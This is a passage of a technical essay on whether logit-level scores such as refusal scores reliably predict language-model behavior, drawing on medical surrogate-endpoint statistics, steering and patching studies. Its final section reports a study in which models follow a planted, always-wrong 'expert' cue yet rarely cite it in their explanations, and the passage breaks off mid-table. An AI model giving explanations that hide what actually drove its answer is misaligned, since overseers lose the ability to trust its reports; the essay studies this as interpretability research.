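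In the remaining situation, the intervention improves the surrogate in some cases and affects the target in others. This is easy to produce with logits, because changing them further has little effect once one token is far ahead. Suppose the refusal score alone determines whether an answer is safe, with a probability of 10% at a score of −2, 90% at 2 and 95% at 10. All prompts start at 2, and steering moves half of them up to 10 and the other half down to −2. The average score rises from 2 to 4, while the share of safe answers falls from 90% to 52.5%. This happens even though there is no direct path or confounding, a higher score always makes a safe answer more likely, and the Prentice criterion holds exactly. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) states more generally that an intervention can lower $T$ even when it raises $S$ on average and $S$ raises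 $T$ on average.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) sets out conditions that together exclude the paradox:

- With and without the intervention, a higher surrogate goes with a better target.
- For every threshold, the intervention leaves at least as many cases above it on the surrogate. A higher average isn't enough.
- At any given value of the surrogate, cases with the intervention do no worse on the target than cases without it.

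The half-up, half-down example violates the threshold condition, because every prompt scored above 0 before steering and only half did afterwards. The damaged text and the misleading score both violate the condition about equal surrogate values. Researchers can check the threshold condition without generating any answers, but the other two require data on $T$.

### Comparing each case with itself

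Confounding arises because researchers compare different cases that have the same surrogate value. Principal stratification avoids this by grouping cases according to the surrogate values they would have both with and without the intervention. Frangakis and Rubin proposed the approach in 2002, and Weir and Taylor (2022) describe it in *Informed decision‐making*.

Each case has two potential values of the surrogate, $S(0)$ without the intervention and $S(1)$ with it, and two potential outcomes, $T(0)$ and $T(1)$. A principal stratum is a group of cases with the same pair of surrogate values. A case's pair does not depend on whether it actually receives the intervention, so treated and untreated cases within a stratum can be compared fairly.

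Frangakis and Rubin call $S$ a principal surrogate if the intervention has no effect on $T$ among cases where $S(0) = S(1)$. This guarantees what they call causal necessity, meaning that the intervention can't change $T$ without changing $S$. They also require $S$ to predict $T$ well in a future study that measures only $S$. *Hard, harder, hardest* adds that in the other strata, where the intervention does change $S$, one would hope it has some effect on $T$.

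In medicine, each patient takes either the drug or the placebo, so researchers have to infer the patient's other result from assumptions. Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* that even infinitely many randomized trials wouldn't reveal how the effects on the surrogate and on the outcome are related within individual patients.

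Causal necessity can also be too easy to satisfy. In the damaged-text example, steering raises the refusal score on every prompt, so no prompt has $S(0) = S(1)$ and the criterion cannot fail. The score therefore passes even though steering makes answers less safe.

### Running the same prompt both ways

Statisticians developed these criteria for patients and customers. What follows about language models is mostly reasoning from the definitions, not a published finding.

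With greedy decoding, researchers can run each prompt with and without the intervention and record $S(0)$, $S(1)$, $T(0)$ and $T(1)$. They can then sort the prompts into principal strata instead of inferring the strata. Suppose steering moves the refusal score by less than 0.1 on 80 of 200 prompts and doesn't change the first token on any of the 80. If 12 of those 80 answers still go from safe to harmful, steering must have affected them by some route other than the choice of opening word. This is evidence of a direct path, and it requires no adjustment or model of confounders.

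Researchers can also count the prompts on which the score improved but the answer became harmful. An average can hide these cases. If steering makes 30 answers safe and 20 others harmful, the average reflects only the net gain of 10 safe answers. In medicine, *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) derives only bounds on the share of people a treatment harms, since no one can observe the same person's outcome both with and without the treatment.

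Paired runs have limits. Logits almost never stay exactly the same, so researchers have to decide how small a change counts as none, and near a tie even a very small change can flip the first token. Sampling is a bigger complication, because a prompt no longer has one answer with steering and one without. Reusing the same random numbers in both runs produces pairs, but which answers get paired depends on the method for turning random numbers into tokens. Each prompt's rate of safe answers under each condition is still well defined, and researchers can estimate it by sampling many answers.

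Paired runs also don't remove confounding from a correlation across prompts. If blatantly harmful requests have higher refusal scores and also get safer answers, running every prompt twice won't show whether raising the score makes an answer safer.

### Setting the score directly

An experimenter can find out whether the surrogate carries the whole effect by changing the score itself. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues describe a family of methods that treats the surrogate as something researchers could set separately from the treatment. In medicine this is often only a thought experiment, because no one can fix a patient's blood pressure at a chosen value while leaving everything else alone. In a model, researchers can add 2 to the logit of "Sorry" at the first position, which raises the refusal score by exactly 2 and changes nothing else in that pass. They can also steer the model but reset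 the first-position logits to their unsteered values.

These two extra runs separate the explanations that looked identical before. In the damaged-text example, suppose that the 10 points per unit are a real effect of the score. The changes in safe answers would be:

| | Steering damages the text | The score is confounded |
|---|---|---|
| Steer as usual | −10 points | −10 points |
| Raise the score by 2 without steering | +20 points | −10 points |
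| Steer, but keep the old score | −30 points | 0 |

This design is called a mediation experiment, and researchers have begun to run such experiments on real models. The results are easiest to interpret when the surrogate is an output logit, since there is only one obvious way to change it. If the surrogate is internal, such as how far an activation points along a refusal direction, researchers can set it at different layers or positions, and each choice may have its own side effects. Setting the surrogate is then another intervention that may affect behavior directly, without going through the surrogate.

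### One position or every position

The score at the first position has a narrow role in producing the answer. It affects the text only through which token the system picks there. In the simplified case where every answer begins with "Sorry" or "Sure", let $p$ be the probability of "Sorry", $a$ the share of safe answers among those that begin with "Sorry", and $b$ the share among those that begin with "Sure". The overall share of safe answers is

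$$P(\text{safe}) = p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

The first-position score determines $p$ but gives no information about changes in $a$ or $b$. An edit to the first-position logits alone can change only $p$, so its whole effect passes through the surrogate. Steering can also change $a$ and $b$ if researchers add the vector at every step, or if later positions attend to prompt activations that the vector changed.

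For example, suppose a model opens with an apology 90% of the time ($p$), and its answers are safe 98% of the time when it does ($a$) and 20% of the time when it doesn't ($b$). About 90% of its answers are then safe. Now suppose steering leaves the first position unchanged but makes the model more likely to comply after apologizing, so that $a$ drops to 60%. Only 56% of answers are now safe, but the surrogate has not changed, so the Prentice criterion fails badly.

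The next-token distributions at every position do carry the whole effect. For a prompt $x$ and an answer made of tokens $y_1$ to $y_n$, the probability of the answer is

$$P(y_1, \dots, y_n \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where each factor is the probability after the decoding settings have been applied. If two versions of a model have the same next-token distribution after every possible beginning of an answer, they produce the same texts with the same probabilities. A judge that sees only the text must then find the same rate of safe answers. So the complete set of distributions satisfies the Prentice criterion for any intervention, however the intervention works inside the model.

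In Prentice's 1989 formulation, the surrogate $S$ is the whole history of a measurement up to a given time, and a single reading is a special case. Freedman and colleagues suspected that relying on a single reading was part of the problem in the cholesterol trial, since one measurement after a year would probably not capture the drug's effect over more than seven years.

Measuring "every possible beginning" is impractical, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows ten billion beginnings of just two tokens. Researchers can record the distributions along one fixed answer, such as the one the unsteered model wrote, but once the steered model picks a different token, it is continuing from a beginning they haven't measured. The practical way to learn which beginnings matter is to let the steered model write, and a judge can then read its answers. Averaging the changes over positions gives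 a manageable number but loses the guarantee.

Researchers therefore need to test how much of an answer they have to look at, and Weon and Kang (2026) offer some evidence in *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans*. Without intervening on activations, they scored how differently two models began their responses to the same prompt, using only the first 50 characters, and checked whether the score picked out prompts that one model refused and the other answered. The score's AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.985 against a keyword rule applied to the same 50 characters but only 0.592 against a judgment of the full responses. The keyword rule flagged 13 pairs as disagreements, but both models had refused in 11 of them. Weon and Kang caution that the refusal result depends on how one labels contested cases.

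Their more controlled test used questions with known answers and changed only the length of the opening. At 50 characters, the score's AUC was 0.184 higher against a simple text match than against whether the answer was correct. From 120 characters onward, the gap was at most 0.045. A slightly longer opening therefore removed most of the discrepancy for short factual answers, but detecting compliance that follows a paragraph of apology would require a much longer one.

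## Do effects on the surrogate predict effects on behavior?

A single experiment measures an intervention's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the target. The ratio of the two effects may be peculiar to that intervention, and whether it is can't be determined from one experiment. *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000) therefore combines many trials. Each trial contributes one pair of effects, and the surrogate is valid to the extent that effects on the surrogate predict effects on the target. This is across-intervention surrogacy, known in medicine as trial-level surrogacy. The blood pressure analyses had the same structure.

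### Six edits, six data points

Let $\Delta S_i$ be the effect of intervention $i$ on the surrogate and $\Delta T_i$ its effect on the target. Researchers first estimate both effects for every intervention, and then fit a straight line through the pairs:

$$\Delta T_i = a + b\,\Delta S_i + e_i$$

Here $e_i$ is how far intervention $i$ lies from the line. Trial-level R-squared is the share of the variation in target effects that the line accounts for:

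$$R^2_{\text{trial}} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(e_i)}{\mathrm{Var}(\Delta T_i)}$$

Burzykowski, who co-wrote the paper, calls a surrogate "valid at the trial-level" when this number is close to 1. Weir and Taylor describe a version of the model by Daniels and Hughes in which a surrogate that fits the Prentice criterion has intercept $a = 0$ and slope $b \neq 0$. If $a$ is not zero, interventions that don't change the surrogate still change the target on average, presumably by a path that bypasses the surrogate.

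Suppose researchers make six edits to a model and run each one on the same set of harmful requests.

| Edit | Change in refusal score | Change in safe answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation 1 | −4 | −35 |
| Ablation 2 | −2 | −20 |
| Steering vector 1 | −3 | −10 |
| Steering vector 2 | −1 | −5 |
| Steering vector 3 | +1 | +5 |
| Steering vector 4 | +3 | +5 |

The best-fitting line has a slope of about 5 points per unit of refusal score, and $R^2_{\text{trial}}$ is 0.75. The intercept is about −5 points, but six edits are too few to distinguish that from zero. Another thousand prompts per edit would make the six data points more accurate but wouldn't add any. Splitting the prompts by topic would add data points, much as medical researchers sometimes analyze one large trial site by site, but it would show whether the relationship holds across topics for the same edit, not whether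 it holds for a new edit.

The threshold for $R^2_{\text{trial}}$ is largely a matter of convention. According to Weir and Taylor, IQWiG, a German agency that assesses medical treatments, counts a validation as highly reliable if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is at least 0.85, which corresponds to an R-squared of 0.72. The six edits would fall far short, since their interval starts at about 0.2. Most surrogates in one survey of US cancer drug approvals would also fail. Of 194 approvals that relied on a surrogate, 61% had no documented correlation with mortality, and only 5% had a high one.

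Sofeu and Rondeau (2020), in *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*, report a more basic objection from Gail and colleagues. Unless $R^2_{\text{trial}}$ is exactly 1, which never happens in practice, some uncertainty about the target remains however large the new trial is. Measuring the target directly avoids this limit, because a larger sample can make the estimate as precise as needed. For a language model, even measuring logits on a million prompts can't remove the uncertainty about how a new edit affects the answers.

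Burzykowski and Buyse therefore proposed the surrogate threshold effect, which is the smallest effect on the surrogate for which the prediction interval for the effect on the target excludes zero. *Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention?* applies it to blood pressure and describes it as more robust to measurement error than trial-level R-squared.

In the example with six edits, the refusal score would have to fall by about 5 units before the 95% prediction interval for safe answers lay entirely below zero. None of the edits lowered it that far. With a hundred edits and the same fitted line, spread and R-squared, the threshold would be about 1.8 units. So the number of interventions strongly affects how many predictions an R-squared of 0.75 can support.

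### Why the Prentice criterion doesn't settle the matter

Companies that build products on language models face this problem whenever they revise a prompt or swap one model for another. They can score the new version's outputs offline or run an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version and measures the results. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) of Spotify works out when the offline score is enough to make the decision. He treats each product change as a trial, the offline score as the surrogate, and the result for users as the target.

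The paper proves with two small constructions that the Prentice criterion (that the surrogate carries the whole effect) and across-intervention surrogacy are logically independent.

In one example, the Prentice criterion holds within every intervention, but across-intervention surrogacy fails completely. Each intervention raises the surrogate by 1 or 2 units, and the target responds only to the surrogate. The strength and direction of that response vary across interventions so that the target always changes by +1 or −1. These two changes are equally likely whether the surrogate rose by 1 or by 2, so knowing the effect on the surrogate does not help predict whether the target improves.

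This construction works only if the relationship between surrogate and target differs between experiments even without treatment, which is plausible if the experiments use different models or prompts. If all the edits are tested on one model with one set of prompts, they share the same unmodified runs. Any edit that meets the Prentice criterion must then preserve the relationship found in those runs, so the criterion is more informative about edits to a single model than the proof suggests.

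In the other construction, across-intervention surrogacy is perfect but the Prentice criterion fails. Each intervention raises the surrogate and the target by the same amount, through separate routes and with independent noise, so its effect on the surrogate exactly predicts its effect on the target. But within each experiment, knowing whether a case was treated still helps to predict its target value, because its surrogate value is only a noisy indication of treatment.

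A refusal score could be a useful predictor of later refusal without causing it, provided that each edit changes both. But a new edit might change only one of them. For example, an edit to the first-position logits would change the score but not the later refusal.

### How noise hides a relationship

Researchers never see true effects, only estimates from a limited number of prompts or users. Errors in both estimates make the relationship look weaker than it is. Schultzberg shows that the R-squared calculated from the estimates approaches

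$$R^2_{\text{observed}} = \kappa_S\,\kappa_T\,R^2_{\text{true}}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\text{variance of true effects}}{\text{variance of true effects} + \text{variance of errors}}$$

where $\kappa_S$ is calculated for the surrogate and $\kappa_T$ for the target.

The paper's running example is a customer support agent. Across past changes to the agent, the true effects on the offline score have a variance of 4 and the errors have a variance of 1, so $\kappa_S = 0.8$. For the share of tickets the agent actually resolves, both variances are 0.09, so $\kappa_T = 0.5$. A true R-squared of 0.6 would therefore be measured as $0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.24$, and someone who didn't know about the noise would probably reject a useful surrogate.

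The remedy is to subtract the known error variances before calculating R-squared. In simulations with 200 interventions, a true R-squared of 0.5 and errors as large as the true effects, the uncorrected estimate was too low by 0.37 on average and the corrected one was too high by 0.03. Even with 200 interventions, the corrected estimate had a typical error of about 0.17, so a laboratory with 20 steering vectors shouldn't expect a usable number.

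The correction also assumes that the errors in the two estimates are unrelated. In another simulation, a correlation of 0.3 between the errors made a true R-squared of 0.6 look like 0.86, and a correlation of 0.5 made it look like 0.98. Experiments on model internals are prone to this problem because researchers usually measure the logits and the answers on the same prompts. If a sample contains many prompts on which steering works unusually well, both estimates will be too high. Measuring the logits on one random half of the prompts and the answers on the other half would avoid this.

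Selection can have a similar effect. If a company ran A/B tests only on changes that had already done well offline, its records cover a narrow range of offline effects. In Schultzberg's example, the correction then subtracts more variance than the data contain, and a true R-squared of 0.6 comes out as 1, even though one might expect a narrow range to make the surrogate look weak. Published steering vectors could have the same problem if their developers generated full answers only for vectors that had already moved the logits.

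### Mixing different kinds of intervention

Pooling different classes of change can create a correlation that doesn't exist within any of them. Schultzberg imagines two classes of product change. Within each class, effects on the surrogate and the target are unrelated, and each has a variance of 1. One class averages −3 on both and the other averages +3 on both. The pooled effects have an R-squared of 0.81, which comes entirely from the difference between the classes, so the surrogate doesn't help in choosing between two changes of the same class.

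Pooling can also average a strong relationship with a weak one. In a simulation, one class had an R-squared of 0.72 and another had 0.02, and the pooled figure was 0.27. Schultzberg then used the pooled relationship to approve changes in the weak class, with a rule meant to keep harmful approvals to 5%, but the actual rate was 10.6%.

The six edits in the table above show a mild version of this. The slope is 7.5 points of safe answers per unit of refusal score between the two ablations, but less than 3 across the four steering vectors, so the pooled slope of 5 is wrong for both. With so few edits this could be chance, but ablation and steering may have different side effects, as classes of drugs do. *Bayesian hierarchical meta‐analytic methods for modeling surrogate relationships* develops models for surrogate relationships that vary between drug classes. Schultzberg advises defining the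 classes before looking at the relationship, because anyone who defines them afterwards can choose the grouping that looks best.

### What a given R-squared is worth

Schultzberg turns the surrogate threshold effect into a decision rule. A company releases a change if the offline gain is large enough that the chance of users seeing no benefit, or being harmed, is at most 10%. It drops a change if the offline loss is similarly convincing, and runs an A/B test on any change in between. For the support agent, with all the parameters known exactly, the rule gives the following results.

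| True R-squared | Offline gain needed for release | Changes decided without an A/B test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.8 points | 3% |
| 0.6 | 2.9 points | 20% |
| 0.9 | 1.9 points | 43% |

Even with an R-squared of 0.9, which few surrogates in medicine reach, more than half the changes still need a direct test, because most changes are small and a small effect on the surrogate is compatible with a positive or a negative effect on the target. These figures also depend on how precisely the company measures the new change offline. At an R-squared of 0.6, halving the error in the offline score lowers the release threshold from 2.9 to 2.4 points. Data from more past interventions can't replace that precision, because they only improve the estimate of how the surrogate relates to the target.

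The paper applies the method to real data from Upworthy, a website that showed visitors different headlines for the same article and recorded which ones they clicked. Schultzberg kept 183 pairs of headlines, each pair from a separate experiment. A language model rated from 0 to 100 how clearly each headline conveyed what the reader would get. The difference between the two ratings served as the effect on the surrogate, and the target was the difference in the share of visitors who clicked.

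The corrected R-squared was 0.023. Noise doesn't explain the low value, since $\kappa$ was 0.93 for the ratings and 0.74 for the clicks. The threshold for choosing a headline without an A/B test was 134 points on a scale where the largest possible difference is 100, so every headline had to be tested.

The result is weak evidence about offline scores in general. It compares clarity with clicks, and a headline that withholds the point may well attract more clicks. Schultzberg chose this mismatch deliberately, to show that measuring a surrogate precisely doesn't make it predictive. The comparisons also concern headlines, not changes to a language model. Estimates within the ten classes of headline change ranged up to 0.15, but each class had only 9 to 27 comparisons.

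### Why someone has to keep checking the answers

A surrogate that has passed validation can later stop predicting the outcome, and relying on it makes this harder to notice. Once a company releases changes on the offline score alone and runs A/B tests only when the score is inconclusive, it stops collecting user data on the changes it was most confident about. Schultzberg proves that the results of the remaining tests are compatible with any rate of harmful releases from 0 to 100%.

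In a simulation of this, the relationship shifted partway through, so that offline gains above 2 points became associated with worse results for users. This could happen if developers learned to raise the score without improving the product. The share of releases that didn't help users rose to 31%, against a promised maximum of 10%. A statistical monitor on the remaining A/B tests detected the shift in only 1.7% of runs. When the company tested a random 40% of the changes it would otherwise have released unchecked, the same kind of monitor detected the shift in 96% of runs.

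Interpretability researchers would be in the same position if they generated full answers only for edits with ambiguous effects on the logits. They wouldn't check the edits with the largest logit effects, which often have the largest coefficients and are then the most likely to damage the text. A random sample of these edits needs full answers too. Researchers have less excuse than a company for skipping this check, because it is much easier to run on a model than on live users.

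### Does causal tracing show where to edit?

In a related comparison for edits to a model's internals, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* whether the results of one intervention predict the success of another.

The first intervention is causal tracing, a form of activation patching. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 92%. Adding random noise to the representation of "The Space Needle" cuts this to 0.1%. Researchers then restore the original activations at a few neighboring layers and measure how much of the lost probability returns. A large recovery suggests that those layers carry the fact. Hase and colleagues restored the outputs of five neighboring MLP layers at a time. (MLPs are the components that process each position separately, and earlier work had linked them to factual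 recall.)

The second intervention permanently changes the model's weights so that it gives a false answer, for example that a university in Madrid is in Sweden. ROME, a popular method, does this by altering one MLP layer. Its developers chose the layer using causal tracing results averaged over many facts. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, editing a particular fact should work best at the layers where tracing locates it.

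Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing effects predict editing success, using 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and editing each one at several layers. They measured success as the increase in the false answer's probability, divided by the largest increase possible. At layer 6, the layer usually edited with ROME, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

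They then repeated the analysis with four editing methods and five editing goals to try to bring the two interventions closer together. One of the goals, fact forcing, closely imitates causal tracing.

| Goal of the edit | Most that tracing added to the explained variance |
|---|---|
| Insert a false answer | 0.2 points |
| Restore the answer the model gave under noise | 1.5 points |
| Erase the true answer | 0.3 points |
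| Strengthen the true answer | 1.1 points |
| Force the true answer despite noise (fact forcing) | 3.2 points |

The pattern also held in a second model and a second dataset, and when facts were located by setting activations to zero instead of restoring them. It held even for the 74 facts that tracing placed in only a few layers.

One reason for caution is that ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But this can't be the whole explanation, because when Hase and colleagues scored the same edits on paraphrases of the prompt, the choice of layer explained only 28% of the variance, and tracing still added just 2.4 percentage points.

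They suggest that a model builds up information gradually over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They found this flexibility puzzling, since rearranging a model's layers badly damages it, and left the question open. They don't conclude that causal tracing is wrong, because it identifies where information about a fact is present during a run, which turns out to be a different question from where best to change the fact.

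Hase and colleagues show that a large effect from one kind of intervention needn't predict a large effect from another, even when both are measured on tokens. Their measure of editing success is itself a token probability, so the study doesn't show that token scores fail to predict behavior. Averaging can hide the mismatch between interventions. ROME's developers averaged over facts when they compared tracing and editing layer by layer, and the two seemed to agree, but the agreement disappeared when Hase and colleagues looked at individual facts. Their data cover short factual prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters, so other behaviors and larger models could differ.

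### Predicting which concepts can be steered

A later study, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026), had more success at predicting the effects of an intervention. It used the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to activations from an earlier layer. For each concept, Billa calculated the share of prompts on which the correct answer already had the highest logit at a given layer, and predicted that steering would work best for concepts, and at layers, where this share was high.

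Billa tested it on 24 concepts, each with two possible answers and prompts in a consistent format. The steering vector was the average activation for one answer minus the average for the other. In five models, a concept's highest logit-lens share at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with its largest steering effect. On one Llama model, the continent concept had a share of 0.70, and steering raised the target answer's probability by 77 percentage points. For concepts with shares below 0.05, the typical change was under one percentage point.

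This study also measures success by the change in one token's probability. The result therefore shows that one token-level measurement predicts another, which is less surprising than predicting behavior would be. Billa explains that the model's final scoring step is roughly linear, so a steering vector raises the target token's probability if the vector itself gets a high score for that token. The logit lens measures how well the concept lines up with the same scoring step.

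Part of the correlation also comes from concepts that are near zero on both measures. Among concepts with a share above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 on two of the smaller models but stayed at 0.84 or higher on the other three. One exception was a gender concept with a share of 0.50, where steering raised the probability of "she" by only about one percentage point. Billa attributes this to "she" already having a probability of about 40%, but that leaves plenty of room for an increase, so there is probably another cause.

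The prediction also depended on comparing concepts with similar prompt formats and numbers of possible answers. Across concepts that differed in these respects, the correlation was 0.18 and not statistically significant. This resembles Schultzberg's warning about pooling, except that here pooling hid a relationship instead of creating one.

In one example of generated text from Billa, steering Gemma-2-2B toward "Paris" at a layer chosen with the logit lens made it continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". Steering at the middle layer, a common default, had no effect. Billa's examples show that a change in token probability can carry over into generated text, but they are too few to estimate how reliably it does. Refusal may follow a different pattern, since Billa reports that steering it works at the middle layer of a small Llama model, while steering toward factual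 answers failed at the middle layer of Gemma. Billa names tests on longer answers as the main next step.

Optimization may explain why the logit lens predicted steering but causal tracing didn't predict editing. ROME searches for a change that produces the desired answer, so it can succeed at layers that aren't especially suited to it. Steering with a difference between averages involves no such search, and works only if the direction already points toward the right token. If this is right, a measurement taken before an intervention will be more useful for simple interventions than for optimized ones.

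### When steering goes far beyond natural activations

A relationship found in one set of interventions holds in another only if the two sets are similar enough. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that patching and steering are similar enough.

They began with an edit that clearly changed what the model was computing with. They trained models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one, then changed the internal representation of one written state while leaving the text alone. The main model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% to 91% of cases, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. In one version of the task, a steering vector built from averages produced the desired next state almost as often, 64% of the time. But at most 13% of that vector (measured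 by squared length) lay in the part of the activation that represented the state. The two edits would look much the same from the outputs alone.

They then studied steering on ordinary language tasks, using prompts with examples of a task followed by a new item. A correct prompt might pair each English word with its Spanish translation. A shuffled prompt pairs the words with the wrong translations, so the examples no longer demonstrate the task. The steering vector is an average, over many correct prompts, of the outputs of attention heads that help with the task. Adding it to the model's activations on a shuffled prompt can restore the correct answer.

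If the vector works by recreating the activation that a correct prompt naturally produces, copying in that natural activation at the same layer should also work. The vector should also still work when scaled down to the size of the natural difference between the two prompts. Shih and colleagues tested both predictions on 64 new prompts in each of two models. They measured how much each intervention raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to an alternative, and compared this with the gain from copying in the natural activations at that layer and every later one.

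| Intervention at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Copy in the natural activation | 1% | −2% |
| Steer at the natural size | 1% | 2% |
| Steer at the usual size | 54% | 82% |
| Usual size relative to the natural change | 77 times | 26 times |

Steering worked only when the vector was far larger than any change the model would normally undergo at that point. In Llama, other vectors of the same size had little effect or the opposite effect, so the vector's direction mattered. In Qwen, the vector meant for the task had an effect of 54%, while three comparison vectors, including one for a different task, had effects of 61% to 67%. A random vector had an effect of 18%. A researcher who saw only the 54% might conclude that the vector represents the task, even though several other large vectors worked at least as well.

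The experiment covers one task and one layer in each model, and Shih and colleagues chose these because steering worked well there. The natural activation might also have worked if they had copied it at several positions or at a later layer. The outcome is again a token-level score, so the experiment doesn't show how such large vectors affect longer answers.

The size of an intervention bears on which other interventions belong in the same class. A logit difference that predicts changes in the model's answers across many patches with natural activations may not predict them for a steering vector, even one with the same effect on the logits. If the vector is 26 or 77 times as large as the natural change, it may affect the rest of the answer in ways that none of the patches did. Researchers would need full answers from steered runs, preferably at several coefficients, before they could trust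 the logit difference for steering.

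## When the score moves and the text does not

An intervention can shift a model's logits without changing the text it writes. The effect may be too small to matter, or text may be too coarse a measure to detect it. To tell which, we need to know what each measure can detect, starting with logit difference, the score that both practical guides to patching recommend.

### The case for logit difference

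Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so it also adds its own amount to the logit difference between two tokens, although a rescaling step before the end makes this approximate. *How to use and interpret activation patching* gives the example of a component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1. In the sentence about John and Mary, where "John" occurs twice, this component always adds 1 to the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Its effect on the probability of "Mary" depends on what the other components add, so by that measure it could look important in one run and negligible in another.

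Logit difference also registers partial effects. Suppose the wrong answer leads by 3 logits, and patching any one of six components would cut that lead by 1. Patched separately, none of the six changes the answer, so a researcher who measures only accuracy might conclude that none of them matters. If the researcher instead keeps each patch in place while adding the next, the answer changes only at the fourth, and that component would seem responsible for the whole effect.

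Scores based on probability have little room to change near either end of their range. Once the right answer is the model's top guess, its log-probability can hardly rise further. A probability that is already low has little room to fall. Zhang and Nanda looked for two attention heads in GPT-2 small that are known to make the correct name less likely. In their corrupted runs, the correct name had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Patching one head lowered it by 0.022, but the probability score did not detect the head because this was within the normal spread of effects across all heads. After a harsher corruption that left a probability of 0.0005, the score detected neither head. Logit difference detected both heads under both corruptions.

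The choice of score can also change where a computation appears to happen. According to an influential hypothesis, models recall a fact while processing the last token of its subject. Zhang and Nanda found that patching at that token in GPT-2 XL had 4.33 times as much effect as patching at the subject's middle tokens when they measured probability, but only 1.22 times as much when they measured logit difference. The smaller ratio is much weaker support for the hypothesis.

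### The blind spots of each score

A patch can raise the logit difference by damaging the model. Suppose "Paris" leads "Rome" by 5 logits in the clean run and trails by 5 in the corrupted run. A patch that damages the model so badly that it has no preference between the two brings the difference to 0, which counts as 50% recovery on the usual scale. The guide recommends checking the two answers separately, to see whether the right answer's score rose or only the wrong answer's score fell.

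It also ignores every other token. "Paris" can overtake "Rome" when both have a probability below 0.1%, in which case the model will almost certainly write neither. *Beyond Patching* (2026) therefore also reports the difference between the two probabilities for tasks where other tokens may have much of the probability. This difference can also compare sets of answers. If any year after 1732 is correct, it is the total probability of the correct years minus that of the incorrect ones.

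Measuring only the correct answer's logit has a different problem, since it can miss a component that helps by lowering the logits of the wrong answers. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) measures the change in the correct answer's logit relative to the average change across all the options, and separately records whether the correct answer ranks first.

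KL divergence also registers changes unrelated to the task, but it gives rare tokens almost no weight. Raising one token by 5 logits could take its probability from one in a million to about one in 7,000, with a KL divergence of only about 0.0001. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) shows that, in general, the logits can move arbitrarily far even when the KL divergence is small.

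If researchers have ruled out damage, a logit difference can show that a component carries information distinguishing the two prompts, and how strongly it favors one answer, even if removing the component wouldn't change what the model writes. Some models have backup heads that take over when another head is disabled. In a study the guide cites, they compensated for about 70% of the disabled head's effect. Removing a head that normally contributes 2 logits would then lower the difference by only 0.6, and the model would probably give the same answer.

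### How far the logits have to move

Under greedy decoding, there is a simple condition for when a shift can't change the next token. Let $\gamma$ be the lead of the top token over the runner-up, and $\varepsilon_i$ the change in the logit of token $i$. Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, prove that the top token stays the same if

$$\max_i \varepsilon_i - \min_i \varepsilon_i < \gamma$$

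They were comparing different programs that run the same model, but the proof covers any change to the logits.

When a 7-billion-parameter model was asked 500 questions, the top candidate for the first token of the answer led the runner-up by a median of 2.31 logits, and by less than 0.35 on about a tenth of the questions. An intervention that changes the logit differences between tokens by less than 0.35 therefore can't change the first token on the other 90% or so, however consistent its effect is.

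### A cue that models follow but rarely mention

Eftekharizadeh encountered this limit while testing whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on what caused the answer. The study used 2,116 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a statement that an expert had chosen a particular option. That option was always wrong. In three models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points compared with the same questions without the cue. When asked to explain, the models rarely attributed their answer to the expert.

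The explanation might leave out the cue because the computation behind it does not use the cue, or the computation might use the cue even though the explanation does not mention it. To find out which, Eftekharizadeh intervened on the activations. The study fixed the answer at the option named in the cue, and the prompt then asked why the model had chosen it. Eftekharizadeh used one set of questions to estimate the direction in which activations at the end of the question change when the cue names a different option. These estimates accounted for about 94% to 97% of the variation in questions held out from the fitting. On the held-out questions, Eftekharizadeh then either erased the part of the activation along the estimated direction or replaced it with its value from a run with a different cue.

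The next-token measure concerns the first word of the explanation. Let $p$ be the distribution for that word in the unmodified run, $p^*$ the distribution after the intervention, and $p'$ the distribution when the prompt really contains the other cue. The effect is

$$\Delta = \frac{\sum_i (p^*_i - p_i)\,u_i}{\sum_i (p'_i - p_i)\,u_i}, \qquad u_i = \log p'_i - \log p_i$$

so 0 means no movement toward the other cue's distribution, and 1 means as much movement as a real change of cue.

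For the written measure, the model wrote up to 48 tokens of explanation under greedy decoding, with and without the intervention. Eftekharizadeh scored each text by how much more probable it was under the other cue than under the original one, and measured the effect as the difference between the two scores. The scores are continuous, but the effect is exactly zero if the two texts are identical.

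| Model | Effect of the cue on answers | Explanations citing the cue | Next-token effect of erasing the direction | Written effects of exactly zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.75% | 0.00% of a real cue change | 1,126 of 1,164 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.43% | 0.28% | 1,987 of 2,010 |
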